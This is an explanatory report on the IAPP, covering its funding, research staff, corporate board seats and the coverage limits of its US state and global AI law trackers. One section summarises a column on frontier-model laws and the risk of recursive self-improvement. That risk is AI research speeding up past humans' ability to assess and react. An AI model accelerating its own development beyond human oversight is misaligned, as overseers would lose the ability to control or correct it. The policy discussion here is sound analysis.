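# The IAPP's research leadership, its AI law trackers and the AI governance profession

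## What the IAPP is and who leads its research

The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) is a not-for-profit membership association founded in 2000 and based in Portsmouth, New Hampshire. It first served people who look after personal data in companies and public institutions. Since 2023 it has also trained and certified people in AI governance, meaning the policies, roles and checks that control how an organisation builds, buys and uses AI. It publishes research for both groups, including two trackers (regularly updated tables of bills, laws and policies). One covers AI bills in the US states and the other covers AI law around the world.

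At the end of 2025 the IAPP counted more than 90,000 members in 155 countries and over 160 local chapters. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft, Google Join AI Advisory Board to Prep Oversight Teams* (2023) put membership at 80,000 in May 2023. The association sells training, conferences and certification, and has awarded about 100,000 certificates. The most visible are its three older privacy credentials, for privacy professionals, managers and technologists. It now offers a fourth credential, the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP).

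ProPublica's *International Association Of Privacy Professionals*, which reproduces data from the association's US tax returns, shows that its revenue grew from $12.0 million in 2013 to $71.3 million in 2024. Services brought in $63.7 million of the 2024 total, or 89%, and most of the rest came from asset sales and investments. The IAPP spent $11.2 million less than it took in that year and held net assets of $94.7 million. For US tax purposes, the IAPP is a business league, the class that also covers chambers of commerce, so donations to it are not tax-deductible. Donations made up about a fifth of revenue from 2013 to 2016 and have been at or near zero since, apart from $3.4 million in 2022.

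Companies can still be a source of income despite the zero under contributions. A company that puts fifty employees through a course is paying for a service, so its money counts toward the 89%. The salaries in the older returns give a fair idea of where the income came from. In 2014, two account executives earned more than $318,000 each, while the head of research earned $221,008.

### From the Westin fellowships to the AI Governance Center

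That head of research was Omer Tene, an Israeli law professor whom the IAPP hired in 2013 to build its research side. That year the association opened the Westin Research Center, named after Alan Westin. He taught public law at Columbia University for 37 years and wrote *Privacy and Freedom* (1967), still one of the main books in the field. The center also keeps Westin's papers and book collection, according to the IAPP's *The legacy of Dr. Alan Westin*. The center did its work through a fellowship, in which recent graduates would spend twelve paid months in Portsmouth researching privacy under Tene, according to Pfeifle in *IAPP Launches Westin Fellowship with Omer Tene as Head*.

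Tene wanted research that people could use. He told Pfeifle that academic work on privacy "too often remains at a level of abstraction inapplicable to day-to-day practice". He also wanted the IAPP to fund research that would influence policy-makers and regulators. This is a bigger ambition than keeping members informed, though it need not involve telling legislatures what to enact.

The fellowship has since expanded from privacy to include AI governance. IAPP's *Westin Fellowship program* lists 21 past fellows up to 2025, usually two a year, followed by David Botero and William Simpson. Several fellows have kept ties to the IAPP. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan, a fellow in 2016–17, now runs its Washington office, and Müge Fazlioglu, a fellow in 2017–18, is now a principal researcher.

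Tene left for the law firm Goodwin in October 2021. Caitlin Fennessy, previously the IAPP's research director, succeeded him as chief knowledge officer, and Tene remained affiliated with the team as a senior Westin research fellow (IAPP, 2021).

The IAPP launched its AI Governance Center on 10 May 2023 to provide content, training, networking and certification. According to its launch letter, the board of directors had approved the plan unanimously. To explain why the center belonged in a privacy association, the IAPP (2023) cited a survey it had run with FTI Consulting. More than half of the respondents who were designing an approach to AI governance were building it on a privacy programme, and more than 40% were using existing privacy assessments to manage AI risk. The overlap between privacy and AI governance is believable, though the figures came from an association about to sell AI training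 to privacy staff. J. Trevor Hughes, the IAPP's president and chief executive, argued for the center in Bloomberg Law, saying there were plenty of principles for AI but too few "tools and structures inside organizations" to carry them out.

The center went five months without a managing director until the IAPP appointed Ashley Casovan on 12 October 2023. She had been director of data and digital for the Canadian government, where she led the work on what the IAPP (2023) called the first national government policy for responsible AI. She had then run the Responsible AI Institute, a non-profit whose president already sat on the center's advisory board. As managing director, she would set the direction of the center's content, deal with regulators and industry, and act as the association's "primary thought leader and public voice" on the subject.

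### Directing the research and writing it

Fennessy has the broadest role of the research leaders. RSA Conference's *Caitlin Fennessy* lists her responsibilities as research, publications, communications, programming and external affairs. She joined in 2019 from the US International Trade Administration, where she had directed Privacy Shield, which let American companies certify that they protected personal data transferred from the European Union. She still held the post in May 2026, when the IAPP listed her among its spokespeople. *IAPP Global Privacy Summit 2026* (2026) recounts her on-stage interview that spring with Federal Trade Commissioner Mark Meador at the association's main US conference.

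Joe Jones directs the Research and Insights team, which produces the reports and trackers, and the IAPP's May 2026 list still has him in that post. He too had worked on cross-border data transfers. AdExchanger's *Noodling The Nuances Of Consent With The IAPP’s New Research Director* reported that he joined the IAPP in January 2023, after working as a lawyer at Covington & Burling and then spending three years in the UK government, where his last post was deputy director for international data transfers. So the two people with the most say over the research made their careers in privacy and trade policy, and the person with a background in AI policy, Casovan, runs a different unit.

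The names printed on each tracker are a better guide to who wrote it than the organisation chart, and their positions alone do not make Jones or Fennessy the author. According to his IAPP staff biography, *Joe Jones*, Jones gives the team "strategic direction" and contributes to its content. In November 2025, the biography listed dozens of conference panels, articles and reports to which he had contributed, including the *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, a salary survey and the United Kingdom chapter of a series on national AI laws. It did not list either of the two AI law trackers. The list may be incomplete, and a director can do a good deal to shape a tracker without being named on it, for instance by deciding what it covers. But the person who read a given bill and chose its labels may well have been a fellow in the first year of a career, since the fellows help to research and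 produce the IAPP's publications.

Fazlioglu is principal researcher for privacy law and policy, also as of May 2026. On the same IAPP list, Saz Kanthasamy is principal researcher for privacy management and Brandon LaLonde is an analyst on Jones's team. Zweifel-Keegan has no research title. He is managing director for Washington, a post he still held in December 2026, and in that role he writes *A view from DC*, a column on federal and state policy.

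### What Casovan and Zweifel-Keegan argue

In the first week of that December both he and Casovan published opinion articles about AI risk.

In *Notes from the AI Governance Center* on 2 December, Casovan described a partly geographical split in which AI risks people focus on. She found that people in the United States, especially on the coasts, talked mainly about catastrophic risk, while people elsewhere were more concerned with near-term harm from systems already in use. The EU's AI Act addresses that kind of harm with its rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Casovan had just come from the IAPP's congress in Brussels, where sessions had moved on from introducing the Act to the details of technical standards, including one for quality management. On her panel, with speakers from the Ada Lovelace Institute and Microsoft, people worried that fear of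 catastrophe could draw attention away from the problems organisations have with AI now.

Casovan did not choose between the two concerns. She thought both camps wanted people to direct the growth of AI, stay involved throughout a system's life and carry out independent audits. Her one real disagreement was with the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who had each just published an essay on keeping humans in control. She replied that the decisions also belong to those who buy, use and govern the systems.

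The evidence is thin. It is mostly what she heard at events, and people who travel to a compliance congress in Brussels would talk about compliance deadlines anyway. The conclusion also suits an association whose members do the governing. It could still be right, since a hospital that buys a diagnostic tool does decide who checks its output, whatever the developer intended.

Two days later, in *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan turned to catastrophic risks and asked what the law was trying to regulate. The first laws on frontier models (the largest and most capable general-purpose AI models) treated each model as a finished object. He included California's SB 53, the similar laws in New York and Illinois, and the strictest tier of the EU's rules for general-purpose AI in this group. These laws select models by the computing power used to train them, then require safety frameworks, pre-release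 tests and incident reports.

He saw problems with both halves of that design. Computing power is a poor guide to what a model can do, and a check before release can miss what happens between releases, when a company uses its newest model internally to help build the next one. People call that loop recursive self-improvement once it can sustain itself. Zweifel-Keegan cited a November warning from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, that public evidence could not rule out AI research accelerating so sharply within a couple of years that humans could no longer assess the dangers and react.

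A second kind of proposal would therefore regulate speed. Amodei had suggested a limit of 60 to 90 days on using a new frontier model to improve its successors, along with mandatory testing by government or licensed testers who could block a model. A bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives, the RSI Safety Act, would require developers to report quarterly on how far they had automated their research. An expert report for California's governor, published on 18 November, set out how such measures could be added to the state's existing law. Zweifel-Keegan considered it the first government report to do so.

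He noted that recursive self-improvement is still loosely defined, and was more careful about this than the proposals' backers. The loose definition seems a much bigger problem for a speed limit than for a duty to report. A company can describe how much of its research is automated without anyone settling where self-improvement begins, but a regulator who wants to halt self-improvement has to know when it has started.

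### Policy neutrality and corporate seats

In an editor's note above each of these articles, the IAPP describes itself as "policy neutral" and says it publishes opinion so that members can hear a broad range of views. The association uses "policy neutral" to mean that it takes no side on what the law should be. The note is a little odd here because the articles are not by outsiders but by two of the IAPP's own managing directors, one of whom it appointed as its public voice on AI. The note above another column by Zweifel-Keegan, on 30 October, referred to "contributed opinion pieces", but the word "contributed" was gone by December.

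Whether the association is neutral in practice is harder to judge, because people from companies that AI laws regulate help run it. Three of these companies matter most to this question. The IAPP (2025, 2026) announced its newest directors, and its *AI governance* page lists who was advising the AI Governance Center in November 2026.

| Company | IAPP board of directors | AI Governance Center advisory board |
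|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Jessica Lee, head of privacy legal, joined February 2026 | Ashley Pantuliano, associate general counsel, a member in November 2026 |
| Google | Kristie Chon Flynn, data protection officer, joined January 2025 and still a director in March 2026 | Keith Enright, then chief privacy officer, from May 2023; still a member in November 2026, but by then at the company Harvey |
| Microsoft | Julie Brill, chief privacy officer in 2023, a director in the tax returns for 2021 to 2024; had left by February 2026 | Julie Brill from May 2023; nobody from Microsoft in November 2026 |

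The board's five officers for 2026, who were still in place that March, came from Workday, General Motors, Mastercard, GE HealthCare and the technology investor Prosus. In November 2026, the advisory board included members from Oracle, Adobe, Intuit and the model developer Cohere, alongside academics from Oxford and Brown, a lawyer from the US Securities and Exchange Commission and Singapore's data protection commissioner. Five of the center's first 17 advisers also appear as IAPP directors in the 2023 tax return that ProPublica reproduces.

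The board's makeup may simply reflect the profession, since large companies employ many privacy officers and a professional association will naturally draw its leaders from its senior members. The directors were unpaid in 2024, and those the IAPP has announced since are mostly privacy officers and lawyers, whose job is to get their employers to comply with the law. But the same people answer to companies with a stake in how strict the next law is, and they oversee the organisation that explains the law to everyone else. The list of directors alone isn't enough to tell whether those companies' interests influence the IAPP's work.

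A better test is what the staff publish when a director's employer is in trouble. Zweifel-Keegan's October column was about General Motors, which had just agreed to pay $220 million to settle claims by 36 attorneys general that it had mishandled drivers' data. GM's chief privacy and trust officer, Christina Montgomery, was the IAPP's vice chair. Zweifel-Keegan called the outcome "a knockout for driver privacy" in the headline and used it to show why consumer privacy laws make enforcement stronger. One column about an already public settlement is modest evidence, but it counts against the idea that the staff stay silent about a company when one of its executives sits on the board.

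The companies that sell AI governance products are a separate case. In October 2023 the IAPP announced 45 organisations as "foundational supporters" of the new center (*45 Global Organizations Commit to Training AI Governance Professionals*, 2023). *AI Governance Foundational Supporters* describes them as companies that use the IAPP's tools and courses to build up their own teams, which suggests they are customers, but the IAPP has also written that efforts to raise the profession's standing "would not be possible without" such support, as if they were patrons. The tax returns for 2023 and 2024 record no contributions, so any money from supporters came in as something other than gifts.

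Some of the supporters sell software or services for the work the center teaches. They include OneTrust (*Preparing organizations for the next trust frontier*, 2023), Transcend (*IAPP AI Governance Supporter*) and Enzai, all of which advertised the connection. The founder of another vendor, Credo AI, sits on the advisory board. Casovan's *AI Governance Vendor Report 2026* (January 2026) sorted the vendors in this market into categories for the IAPP's readers. The policy-neutrality rule does not address a buyer's guide like this, because it covers laws rather than products. Readers would want to know which companies in such a guide also support or advise the center that produced it.

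The rule also does not address an interest that the IAPP would have even with no companies on its board. The association earns its money from people who need to understand new rules, so a complicated new AI law helps it sell training whichever side wrote the law. This gives it a reason to present AI law as a large, fast-growing field that needs specialists, though no obvious reason to prefer a strict law to a lenient one. A tracker can give that impression of the field without any advocacy, through its makers' choice of which bills to count.

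## How the US state tracker selects and codes AI bills

The IAPP's *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker* (2024) covers only bills that apply across many industries and uses (cross-sectoral bills) and put duties on private organisations. It therefore leaves out most of the AI bills that American legislators introduce. The tracker has been online since 23 May 2024 and combines a chart of bills with a map and a directory of enacted laws. The October 2025 version lists a Westin fellow among its two contributors, David Botero and Cobun Zweifel-Keegan.

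### From bill to chart

The IAPP's *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026), in its edition dated 3 March 2026, excludes bills that bind only government bodies, bills that create a task force or advisory council, and sectoral bills, which apply to a single field such as employment. The IAPP considers sectoral laws too narrow for the chart, though it accepts that they matter to a broad set of businesses.

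The IAPP assigns each remaining bill a legislative stage. State legislatures follow different procedures, so the IAPP reduces them to six stages: introduced, in committee, sent to the other chamber, in committee there, passed by both chambers, and signed by the governor.

One or more letters then show which AI systems the bill covers. The letter A means all systems within the bill's definition of AI, F means frontier, foundation or general-purpose models, D means automated decision-making, and G means generative AI or synthetic content. An asterisk marks provisions that apply only to systems trained on personal data.

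The remaining twelve columns of the row record duties. A number in a column shows who has the duty: 1 for a deployer (an organisation that uses an AI system), 2 for a developer (one that builds it) and 3 for a distributor (one that integrates or imports it).

| Group | Type of provision | What earns a mark |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Programme and documentation | Policies, procedures or a risk-management programme, with internal records |
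| Governance | Assessments | Assessments of risk, impact or effects on rights |
| Governance | Training | Teaching staff about AI governance |
| Governance | Responsible individual | Naming a qualified person to take charge |
| Transparency | General notice | Publishing governance policies or general facts about a system |
| Transparency | Labelling or notification | Telling people up front that they are dealing with AI |
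| Transparency | Explanation or incident reporting | Explaining a decision, or disclosing an incident, afterwards |
| Transparency | Developer documentation | Passing information down to deployers |
| Assurance | Registration | Licensing by, or advance disclosure to, a government body |
| Assurance | Third-party review | Outside audits or assessments |
| Individual rights | Opt-out or appeal | An alternative to the AI's decision, or a way to contest it |
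| Individual rights | Nondiscrimination | Avoiding or reducing discriminatory effects |

### California, Colorado and a missing New York law

The tracker gives California's SB 53 the scope letter F and three marks, all for developers. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan write in *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* that SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to document their internal governance, share that documentation with consumers and the authorities, and report on catastrophic risks, such as an incident that could kill more than fifty people. Those duties fit the tracker's definitions of a governance programme, a general notice and incident reporting.

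The tracker gives Colorado's SB 205, enacted in 2024, the letter D and eight marks. Five marks apply to both developers and deployers, two to deployers alone and one to developers alone. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, the law imposed a duty of reasonable care on those who build or use "high-risk" systems and required annual impact assessments. The tracker's definition of nondiscrimination includes such a duty of care, and annual assessments have their own column.

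The marks count kinds of duty. They don't show how heavy each duty is or how many companies carry it, so they don't measure how strict a law is. SB 205 has eight marks, the most of any signed law, but it never took effect. SB 53 has three and took effect on 1 January 2026.

New York City's Local Law 144 has no row in the chart, although it binds private employers and took effect years ago. It requires employers to regularly audit the algorithms they use in employment decisions for bias, which is the kind of duty the chart records. The IAPP names the law as an example of its sectoral exclusion, because it covers only employment, and excludes a 2024 Illinois law on AI in employment for the same reason. A Manhattan recruiter who consulted the chart would find New York State's law on frontier models but not the city's audit requirement. Colorado's law also covered hiring, but it got a row because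 it covered other areas too, such as housing and lending.

### What a mark leaves out

The IAPP warns that a check mark does not imply identical obligations from one bill to the next. In the IAPP's review of the 2025 session, Zweifel-Keegan and Richard Sentinella, then the association's AI governance research fellow, also disclosed that the tracker codes voluntary measures in the same way as mandatory ones. This is a more serious limitation, because a compliance officer would want to know which measures the company has to take. Many bills encourage voluntary measures by offering a safe harbour, a protection from liability for companies that choose to run a risk programme or assess their systems. Under Texas's HB 149, for example, a company escapes prosecution for a violation that it finds through its own internal review, provided that it substantially follows a recognised framework for managing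 AI risk.

The Texas law also bans some uses of AI, such as systems that incite people to harm themselves. The chart's nondiscrimination column is the only one that covers banned uses, and no column covers whistleblower protections. A bill that sets separate rules for generative AI and for automated decisions gets a single row, and the marks don't show which rules apply to which technology.

The weakest part of the online page is its explanation of "broadly applicable." The page introduces the explanation as the IAPP's position on which AI laws qualify, but the passage is about consumer privacy laws, including Florida's Digital Bill of Rights and Washington's My Health My Data Act. It looks like it was copied from the association's privacy tracker. The contributors can't be following it, because it treats a law as too narrow if, in practice, it reaches only a handful of companies. Only a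 handful of companies build frontier models, so the rule would exclude SB 53 and its New York counterpart, which are both on the chart. The notes in the 2026 edition are much clearer, but they don't mention a second person checking the coding. The IAPP does ask readers to email it about missing bills.

Baker Botts' *Tracking US State AI Governance Legislation* recommended the tracker when only Colorado and Utah had enacted laws of this type. The law firm correctly described what the tracker excludes and presented the chart as a tool for general comparison, to be used alongside the text of the laws. That is a sensible way to use it, but one firm's recommendation is little evidence of how widely lawyers rely on the chart, and no evidence of whether legislators do.

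### The chart in March 2026 and the laws that followed

The March edition lists eight signed laws in five states. Three are from California (AB 2013, SB 942 and SB 53), two are from Utah (SB 149 and SB 226), and Colorado, New York and Texas have one each. It also lists 55 active entries from 22 states, some of which pair a House bill with its Senate companion, and two inactive bills from New Mexico. Illinois has twelve of the active entries. Thirteen of the 55 include provisions on frontier or general-purpose models.

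Three states then changed their AI laws within two months, beginning with Colorado, where the tracker had already been out of date once. When the IAPP updated the page on 6 October 2025, it still gave 1 February 2026 as the date SB 205 would take effect. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Increase Transparency for Algorithmic Systems* (2025) records that the governor had signed a bill on 28 August, more than five weeks earlier, that moved the date to 30 June. The old date was still the law in October because that bill did not take effect until 25 November, but a company planning its compliance work would have wanted the new one.

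The June date did not hold either, because on 14 May 2026 the governor signed SB 26-189, which repealed SB 205 and replaced it with a narrower law. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) sets out the new duties, which begin on 1 January 2027. Developers must give deployers technical documentation. Deployers must tell people when they are dealing with an automated system, explain its role within 30 days of an adverse decision, and offer human review on request. ArentFox Schiff noted that the new law drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments. Under the tracker's definitions, Colorado should therefore lose its mark for assessments and probably the one for nondiscrimination. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) added that a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the new law too.

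Connecticut enacted SB 5 on 27 May 2026, according to Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill Into Law*. In March the tracker had coded the bill F and G, with three marks, all for developers. The finished law has 39 sections. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* describes rules on companion chatbots, hiring software, social media, labels for AI-generated content and layoff notices, as well as protection for whistleblowers at frontier developers. The law also requires employers that use AI to help choose staff to tell applicants and employees. That duty falls on deployers, but the March row showed no duties for deployers. Legislators may have added it later, or the tracker's contributors may have left it out as a sectoral provision. Either way, a reader who relied on that row would have missed much of what the law requires.

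Illinois followed on 6 July with SB 315, a law on frontier models. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies it as the first state law to require developers of these models to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. SB 315 was not among the twelve Illinois entries on the March chart. This may not have been an oversight, since legislatures often put new text into an old bill, but that practice limits how well a list of pending bills can alert readers to upcoming laws.

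At least ten laws in seven states would meet the tracker's rules once Connecticut and Illinois are added and Colorado's replacement law is counted instead of the original. The total may be higher because the Future of Privacy Forum also lists Washington among the states with laws on marking AI-generated content, and Washington had no signed law on the chart in March.

### Trends in the 2025 and 2026 sessions

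In their review of the 2025 session, Sentinella and Zweifel-Keegan saw legislators moving towards what they called "grab-bag" bills, with separate rules for several technologies. Most bills on the Colorado model failed. Virginia's governor vetoed one, and Connecticut's passed the state senate but never reached a vote in the house. Bills on generative AI would either make developers disclose their training data or make companies tell people that they are dealing with AI or looking at its output.

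The Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that also follows privacy and technology law, reached a similar view from a different set of bills. Gluck, Do and Rice (2025) found in *The State of State AI* that states had turned from broad frameworks to narrower, disclosure-based laws. No state passed a broad new law on high-risk systems that year.

In early 2026, Botero and Zweifel-Keegan identified five trends for the new session. Legislators were narrowing their bills further. They were also copying California on frontier models, and New York's governor had signed the RAISE Act on condition that it be amended to nearly match California's SB 53. More than 60 bills in 30 states dealt mainly with chatbots. Twelve bills in eight states would let people appeal automated decisions. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan thought the fastest-growing trend was bills about companies that use personal data to set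 a different price for each customer.

Later events support them fairly well. Illinois adopted a frontier law, and Colorado's new statute lets people ask for human reconsideration. The Future of Privacy Forum counted eight states with rules for companion chatbots before Connecticut joined them. Connecticut also passed a bill that regulates data-driven pricing.

Botero and Zweifel-Keegan acknowledge that the tracker mostly leaves out chatbot and pricing laws, which the IAPP treats as too specific. Excluding chatbot laws is a judgement call, since chatbots are generative AI systems and the chart has a letter code for those. If states keep preferring narrow laws to general ones, the tracker will cover a shrinking share of the laws companies have to follow.

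### Why the bill counts disagree

Gluck and colleagues counted 210 bills in 42 states in 2025. They included any bill that could directly or indirectly affect how companies develop or use AI, including rules for government agencies that would also affect the agencies' suppliers. They left out bills on elections, housing and criminal law, among others. Of the bills that affect companies directly, eleven had become law by October and nine were waiting for a governor's decision.

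The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), which serves state lawmakers and their staff, tracks a much broader range of bills than the IAPP tracker does. The supplement by Gluck and colleagues gives NCSL's 2025 total as 1,033 AI-related bills, including ones on AI use in schools, state spending and child sexual abuse material.

| Source | What it counts | Bills | Laws |
|---|---|---|---|
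| IAPP, March 2026 | Cross-sectoral bills that bind private organisations | 57 entries not yet law | 8, of which 4 date from 2025 |
| Gluck and colleagues, 2025 | Bills that could affect private-sector AI | 210 | 11 signed, 9 awaiting a governor |
| NCSL, 2025, in the supplement by Gluck and colleagues | All AI-related bills | 1,033 | Not given |

All four 2025 laws on the IAPP's chart are among the twenty that Gluck and colleagues list. Most of the other sixteen concern a single field or product, such as therapy, hiring or companion chatbots. So the two organisations largely agree about what legislatures did in 2025 but differ over which laws to include.

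The figures for "private sector" bills are harder to reconcile. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan cite the NCSL for 589 such bills in 2025, while the supplement's breakdown of NCSL bills puts only 10.5% of them, or about 108, under "private sector use". Much of the gap probably arises because health, housing and employment have their own categories in that breakdown. A bill about insurers using AI to deny claims would fall under health, although insurers are private companies. Adding those three categories, plus energy, notification, provenance and "responsible use", brings the total to about 466, still well short of 589. Some bills may carry more than one tag, or the NCSL may have counted again later in the year, but neither publication explains its figure.

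For a company, the most useful number in the supplement is 295, the count of bills that would put obligations on industry. However, the bills with and without such obligations add up to 980, not 1,033. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan also compare the 589 with an NCSL figure of 86 for 2023. That would be nearly sevenfold growth in two years if the NCSL applied the same filter both times.

The chart has eight laws, which makes AI law look like a small field, though the IAPP may benefit when it looks large. The accompanying articles give bigger numbers and describe state regulation as showing no sign of slowing.

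### Bill counts and federal preemption

These numbers matter in Washington because Congress can override state law, a power called preemption. In 2025 the House Energy and Commerce Committee proposed a moratorium on enforcing state AI rules, but the Senate dropped it from the final bill. President Trump then signed an executive order creating a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Six months later, states were regulating AI more, according to the Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations. Some are forging ahead* (2026).

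Congress returned to the idea in June 2026, with a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The draft would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", as quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, and would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. A Senate draft in September went further. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that it would override state AI laws and let the federal government stop a model's release.

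The usual argument for preemption is that companies face a patchwork of conflicting rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology firms, repeated this argument on 1 December 2026 in a press release, *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026). The association warned of differing definitions, duties and enforcement standards, and called for a consistent national approach.

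A count of introduced bills is poor evidence for that argument. On average, fewer than 15% of the bills that state lawmakers introduce become law, according to MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws*, and many of the 1,033 would put no duty on any company. Even a count of enacted laws does not show conflict, because ten laws that require the same thing are less trouble than two that contradict each other. State laws on frontier models have mostly converged. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) called the California, New York and Illinois laws "substantially harmonized" and, in effect, a national standard. Lawmakers quoted by Dougherty (2026) estimated that the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market.

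Opponents of preemption can't draw much support from the tracker's small total either. It leaves out the chatbot laws of at least nine states, and a company that runs a companion chatbot has to follow them all. Those laws exempt different products, but they also overlap. Connecticut, Washington and Georgia all require a chatbot to remind minors every hour, and adults every three hours, that it is not human. Deciding whether such laws amount to a patchwork requires comparing them clause by clause.

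The scope letters are more useful than the totals for identifying which laws a federal bill would displace. The House draft targeted model development, so the frontier laws, marked F, would be the most likely to be displaced. Colorado's new statute has a better chance of surviving because it mainly governs how companies use automated systems to make decisions about people. The Senate draft, as reported, would override state AI laws more generally, which could include Colorado's.

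## How the global tracker follows AI law and policy

The IAPP's global tracker is older than its state chart and much less systematic. It describes in prose what selected governments are doing about AI, whereas the state chart codes each bill by fixed rules. The IAPP launched the tracker in 2023 as the *Global AI Legislation Tracker* and had renamed it the *Global AI Law and Policy Tracker* by January 2024. The new name was more accurate, since most governments in the first version had strategies and guidelines but no AI law.

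The tracker's coverage grew from 15 jurisdictions in the IAPP's *Global AI Legislation Tracker* (2023) to 29 in the January 2026 edition of its *Global AI Law and Policy Tracker*. Three editions circulate as PDFs.

| Date on the PDF | Jurisdictions | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 25 August 2023 | 15 | First version, with each country's rank in a commercial AI index |
| January 2024 | 24 | Nine additions, including Argentina, Egypt, Indonesia and Taiwan; no more index ranks |
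| January 2026 | 29 | Hong Kong, Kenya, Nigeria, Turkey and Vietnam added |

The IAPP also updated the tracker in late 2024 and in June 2025. The dates on the PDFs are slightly earlier than those the IAPP gives elsewhere. *Tracking evolving policy paradigms in a hallmark year for AI governance* (Sentinella, 2024) dates the early-2024 update to February, and the tracker's web page points to a February 2026 article on the latest update.

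The *Global AI Law and Policy Tracker* names four contributors. William Simpson, a former Westin fellow, is now an associate at the law firm Crowell & Moring. Sachal Denney was a summer intern, and Vasilios Antonopoulos is a Westin fellow. Of the four, only Müge Fazlioglu holds a senior research post at the IAPP. The group is small and mostly junior for the task of following 29 legal systems in a dozen or more languages, so it unsurprisingly relies on secondary sources and readers. The IAPP credits "valuable input" from AI governance professionals and asks readers to email the research team about any gaps.

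### What an entry holds

Each entry has four columns: AI-specific laws or policies, the relevant authorities, other relevant laws, and the wider context. In Kenya's short entry, for example, the first column lists a 2025 national AI strategy, a draft code of practice from the standards bureau, and a robotics and AI bill proposed by the Robotics Society of Kenya. The second lists a ministry and a task force. The third lists four statutes already in force, including the Data Protection Act, and the fourth describes a white paper by a technology policy group.

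Nothing in the first column of Kenya's entry is binding law, and the robotics bill listed there comes from a private society. Readers can tell this from the wording, but the tracker has no code to distinguish statutes from strategies or proposals. The third column is probably the most useful for the IAPP's members, because a company that handles personal data in Kenya has to follow the Data Protection Act whether or not the robotics bill passes.

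The online tracker combines a chart, a map and a directory of the same jurisdictions. The map shows only which places the IAPP covers. In the PDFs, the IAPP warns in a note beside the map that it does not represent how active governments are on AI law.

The IAPP acknowledges that the tracker covers only a "subset of jurisdictions" and omits some initiatives within them, but it doesn't explain how it chooses the subset. It nevertheless concludes in the tracker's introduction that AI governance "often, if not always" begins with a national strategy or ethics policy rather than legislation. This may well be true, but a hand-picked list can't establish it. If contributors tend to add countries after those countries publish a strategy, the tracker would show this pattern even if it didn't hold elsewhere.

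The entries can't be used to rank countries by strictness either. In the January 2026 edition, Singapore takes up nearly two pages, mostly on voluntary frameworks, testing toolkits and guides, while South Korea, which has a comprehensive AI law with fines, takes up one. Dropping the country ranks that appeared in the 2023 edition improved the tracker. They came from Tortoise Media's Global AI Index, which measured investment, innovation and implementation, so readers could learn nothing about either country's laws from Singapore's third place or Japan's twelfth.

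The tracker works well as an introduction to a country's approach to AI. Someone whose employer is about to sell an AI product in Israel can learn in five minutes which ministries matter, that the government favours voluntary standards and regulation by sector, and that the privacy authority has drafted guidance on AI. They can also see that South Korea has taken a different approach, but they would have to read the laws themselves to learn the employer's duties.

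The contributors also fix mistakes. The IAPP's January 2024 edition described Mauritius and Indonesia as parties to the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). By January 2026, the entry for Mauritius no longer made this claim, and the entry for Indonesia instead described it as a party to the G20 principles, which draw on the OECD's. Neither entry marks the change, so a reader who had relied on the earlier edition would not know that it had been corrected.

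### Japan and South Korea, then and now

In August 2023, the entry for Japan began by stating that the country had no comprehensive AI regulation. The government preferred "agile governance", meaning non-binding guidance and self-regulation by companies. The January 2024 edition dropped that first sentence and added a national strategy and more guidelines, but described the same approach.

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025. The tracker's entry on Japan describes the Act as a light-touch law that requires companies to cooperate with government safety measures. According to the entry, the law also lets the government publicly name companies whose use of AI involves a human rights violation.

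The official English text, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology* (2025), supports only part of this. Under Article 7, businesses that develop or use AI "must cooperate" with the measures of national and local government. Those measures go well beyond safety to include research, shared computing facilities, training and education, which take up much of the Act. Article 16 directs the government to analyse cases where people's rights have been violated and then give guidance, advice or information, or "take other necessary measures". No article mentions publishing a company's name, and the Act has no penalties.

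The entry's claim about a naming power seems to come from the analysis it links to, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*, which says Japanese news outlets had reported that the government would *likely* have the authority to name companies in serious cases. The IAPP's entry presents this prediction as a provision of the law. The prediction could still come true, since a government might argue that "other necessary measures" include publicity. Japanese Law Translation's *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development*, a one-page government summary, lists "announcement to business operators and citizens" among the measures. But this means giving information to businesses, not telling the public about them, and the Japanese version on the same page uses the ordinary term for providing information.

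The IAPP's description of the duty to cooperate was closer to the official translation than that of its source, the Future of Privacy Forum, which worked from a machine translation and described a non-binding duty to "endeavor to cooperate". The official translation uses "must", though the difference may not matter much in practice because there is no penalty attached.

The entry's most practical gap is that its five listed authorities for Japan don't include the AI Strategic Headquarters, which the Act created to draft the national AI plan and coordinate policy. The Headquarters is missing even though the Act had been fully in force since 1 September 2025, according to the OECD's policy repository. The prime minister chairs it, and every other cabinet minister is a member. It would be a good starting point for a company that wanted to know what it might have to cooperate with.

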